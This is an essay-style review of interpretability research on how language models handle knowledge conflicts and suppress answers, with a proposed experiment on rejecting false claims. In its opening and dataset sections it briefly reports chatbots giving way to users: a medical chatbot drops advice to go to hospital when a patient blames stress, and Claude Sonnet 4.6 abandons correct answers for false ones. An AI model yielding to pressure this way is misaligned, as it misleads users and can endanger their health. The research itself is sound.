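The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* has more than 120 pages of main text, including sections on locating and editing knowledge, but no heading mentions knowledge conflicts or the suppression of answers. Copying is at least as prominent as recall, since the induction head is a case study in three chapters. An example about steering involves a kind of conflict. A medical chatbot advises a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice when the patient blames stress. The survey explains how to stop the model from giving in but doesn't trace why it does.

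Two broader surveys give less space to mechanistic work. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has one paragraph on it, covering induction heads, MLP memories, the search for neurons that hold facts, editing, learning dynamics and multi-step reasoning. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 ways to explain language models and classes only two as mechanistic interpretability: ROME, which edits facts, and ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically.

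The lack of a heading is weak evidence that a topic has been neglected, though. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) selected papers by method, such as circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. A review organised this way could include many studies of conflict without giving the topic its own heading.

The claim that research has concentrated on recall now holds only in a weaker form, because conflict has become a research topic of its own. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2024 classification that divides it into conflicts between prompt and memory, between different texts in the prompt, and within memory. But general surveys still give more space to locating and editing facts than to conflict, and very little to suppression. None of them counts papers by mechanism, so nobody has properly tested whether most papers study recall.

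No one seems to have asked researchers why they chose to study recall. Their papers document which datasets, scores and models they used, but it is an inference that these choices steered the field towards recall.

### Facts with one short answer

A fact written as a triple has one expected answer, often a single token, so an experimenter can score a model by one logit or by the difference between two. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Meng and colleagues' experiments as using short prompts and focusing on the final token. This convenience probably attracted researchers to the study of recall, because there is no equally simple score for whether a model has weighed a claim and rejected it.

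A model that rejects "The capital of Poland is London" may begin its reply with "Actually" or "That is wrong". The logits of "Warsaw" and "London" at the first token would not capture this rejection or show why a model answers "Warsaw".

The choice of score even affects where plain recall seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject of a prompt for a similar one, then restored the original MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at different tokens of the subject's name. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

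Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers together, which also made recall look more concentrated. Zhang and Nanda found that this produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects.

### Prompts the model answers correctly

Many datasets keep only facts that the model already completes correctly. This guarantees that the model knows the fact that the prompt contradicts, but it also removes facts that the model knows only weakly, where a claim in the prompt may have the most influence. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its earlier answer for a false one more often when the subject was obscure. Results from filtered datasets may therefore make models look more resistant to false claims than they are.

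Many studies use this filter, but not all do. For example, Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL was right only 49.0% of the time.

Researchers also tend to judge a circuit by how well it reproduces correct answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's errors. They used four circuits for the sentences about Mary and John, including the one that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. They replaced everything outside each circuit with averages and compared its choice of name with that of the full GPT-2 Small. The circuits agreed with the model in 97.3 to 99.5% of cases when it was right, but in only 11.4 to 41.7% when it was wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer.

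The hand-traced circuit looked almost complete by the usual measure, because it preserved 95.6% of the model's average preference for the right name. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain this. In a test with multiple-choice science questions, a Gemma model had answered incorrectly on 38.4% of the examples used to find its circuits. One of these circuits still reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors. Part of the difference arises because a small disturbance can reverse an answer that scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. When the team compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank. For the sentences about Mary and John, the circuits still reproduced correct answers more reliably.

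The team recovered some of the missing parts by adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the hand-traced circuit. This raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one error they traced, the restored parts made a copying head read less from the right name, Katie, and a negative head read more from it, so the model predicted Vanessa instead.

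The study did not include knowledge conflicts, but the same problem could arise with them. A circuit traced on prompts where a model answers "Warsaw" may leave out the components that make it answer "London" on other prompts.

A similar problem affects attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) points out that scoring components by the correct answer finds the circuit that would produce that answer, even if the model usually gives a different one. The study instead recorded the model's own answers to pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and looked for components that favoured the first answer over the second. An experiment on conflicts could use the model's own answers in the same way.

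### Components that oppose the answer

McDougall and colleagues warned that attribution methods designed to find helpful components may miss negative ones and so give a misleading explanation of the model. This bias in the methods is the best documented of the possible causes, because experiments show that particular heads go undetected.

In one test on the Mary and John sentences, Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, which reduced the average probability of the original right answer to 0.03, so a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. To count as important, a head had to lower it by about 0.027, almost to zero. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both known negative heads. Measuring logit differences revealed the heads in both tests.

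A search that keeps only what increases the logit difference can also miss negative heads. ACDC removes connections from a model as long as a chosen score hardly changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that ACDC found no negative heads at any setting when used to maximise the logit difference. It did find them with KL divergence, which compares all of a model's predictions, but only at a permissive setting that also included many heads outside the hand-traced circuit.

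Other methods do take suppression into account. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks connections by the absolute size of their estimated effect, so a strong suppressor can rank as high as a strong copier, but the ranking does not show which is which. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that discarding the sign of a contribution can change a result by orders of magnitude.

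*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates the search for helpful components from the search for all influential ones. Let $f(k)$ be the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves when it contains a proportion $k$ of the connections. The benchmark uses two measures:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Suppose helpful heads add 5 to a logit difference and negative heads subtract 2, so the full model's difference is 3. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a difference of 5, so $f$ is 5/3, or about 1.67. The excess over 1 raises CPR, but CMD counts it as an error of 0.67. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CMD for explaining everything a model does, including undesirable behaviour.

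*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for detecting negative components. If a method correctly ranks strong negative heads near the top, those heads enter the smallest circuits before many of the helpful heads, which lowers $f$ and worsens the score.

When a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, the model may reject the claim mainly by making the stated answer less likely. A search for components that raise the logit for "Apple" would have missed L10H7, which only lowered the logit for "Google". Ortu and colleagues found it because they compared the two logits and looked at both positive and negative contributions.

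### Editing as a practical use

Locating a fact seemed to offer a way to change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes locating and then intervening as an established procedure, and lists editing among the safety applications of interpretability. Researchers also used editing tools for other work. Ortu and colleagues, for example, made their conflict prompts from CounterFact. It is less clear how many researchers studied recall because they wanted to edit facts.

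An edit is meant to remove a disagreement, so its success is little evidence of how a model would weigh one. In CounterFact the new answer is false, and an edit succeeds if the model gives that answer and fails if the model keeps to the true one, for whatever reason. According to *Memory in Large Language Models*, evaluations have also concentrated on the edited fact and neglected related facts that should change with it.

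A successful edit may not explain recall. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits work because they intervene at a step that recall requires, which is not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

### Small open models

Tracing a circuit requires access to a model's weights and many repeated runs, so small open models are the easiest to study. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that researchers have traced part of a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but that the work took substantial resources.

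Ortu and colleagues gave a different reason for choosing GPT-2 Small. Earlier interpretability studies had used it more than any other model, so using it made their own results easier to compare with previous work. The model may have become popular because it takes little compute to run, and its popularity then gave later researchers a reason to keep using it.

GPT-2 Small is poorly suited to studying how models reject false claims. It almost always predicted the false answer on Ortu and colleagues' prompts, which left few cases of rejection to study. It also had no post-training, which can greatly change how often a model agrees with false claims.

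### The case for studying recall first

Researchers also had good scientific reasons to begin with recall. They cannot identify a conflict without knowing what a model would answer without the contrary claim. To explain the outcome, they also need some account of how the model produces each answer. Ortu and colleagues described copying and recall as well studied separately. They built on existing accounts of both and used methods that others had developed for single mechanisms. Similarly, two of the heads that McDougall and colleagues explained as copy suppressors first drew attention in Wang and colleagues' circuit for a task without conflict.

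This defence explains the early focus on recall better than the present one. Researchers still disagree about recall, and Hochman and colleagues' evidence of redundant routes suggests that they may not agree soon. They can study conflict without resolving that disagreement first.

Studies of copying and suppression can also correct the account of recall. Campregher and colleagues showed that much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 Small could be copying from the subject's name. Lv and colleagues found that the model's last layer makes the right capital less likely, so the final probability understates what earlier layers have recalled.

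### What an experiment on rejection needs

An experiment on rejection needs true and false statements that are otherwise alike. Two countries and their capitals are enough for a minimal set:

| Statement in the prompt | City the model could copy | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is Warsaw. | Warsaw | True |
| The capital of Poland is London. | London | False |
| The capital of the United Kingdom is London. | London | True |
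| The capital of the United Kingdom is Warsaw. | Warsaw | False |

Each city and each country appears in one true and one false statement, so no single word reveals which statements are false. For each component, let $r$ be the amount by which it lowers the logit of the stated city. The experimenter can then compare the averages:

$$F = \bar{r}_{\text{false}} - \bar{r}_{\text{true}}$$

A component that responds to falsehood should have a positive $F$. A copy-suppression head like L10H7 should have an $F$ near zero or below it, because it suppresses the stated city more strongly when recall predicts the same city. A positive $F$ would not be enough to show that a head responds to falsehood, because the head might react to "Poland" and "London" only because they rarely occur together. The result would therefore have to hold for other relations too, and changing the head's response should also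 change whether the model accepts the claim.

Prompts should attribute the same statements to different sources, such as an atlas, a rumour and a user's opinion. If a component makes the model less likely to output the stated city whenever the source is a rumour, whether or not the statement is true, it is discounting the source. The wording should also vary, because exact repetition accounts for much of the copying in earlier experiments.

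In some prompts, the claim that contradicts the model's memory should be true. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Nur-Sultan to Astana in 2022, and a model trained only on text from 2021 should accept a reliable report of the change. A mechanism that rejected every contradiction would handle the false statements in the table well, but it would also reject this true report.

*Task Matters* has a useful test for what a model believes. An answer counts as a belief only if the model gives it for every wording of a question and rejects the alternatives. The test is deliberately strict, and the study treats the resulting set of beliefs as a lower bound. The study then creates contradictions of different strengths and tasks that require the prompt, memory or both. To study doubt too, an experimenter could keep the less consistent cases as a separate group.

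The model should be free to answer in full sentences, so that it can repeat the claim, correct it, qualify it or decline to answer. To trace the circuit, the experimenter could compare logits at the first token where an answer that accepts the claim and one that corrects it differ. Any circuit found this way should reproduce the model's behavior both when it wrongly accepts a claim and when it rightly rejects one.
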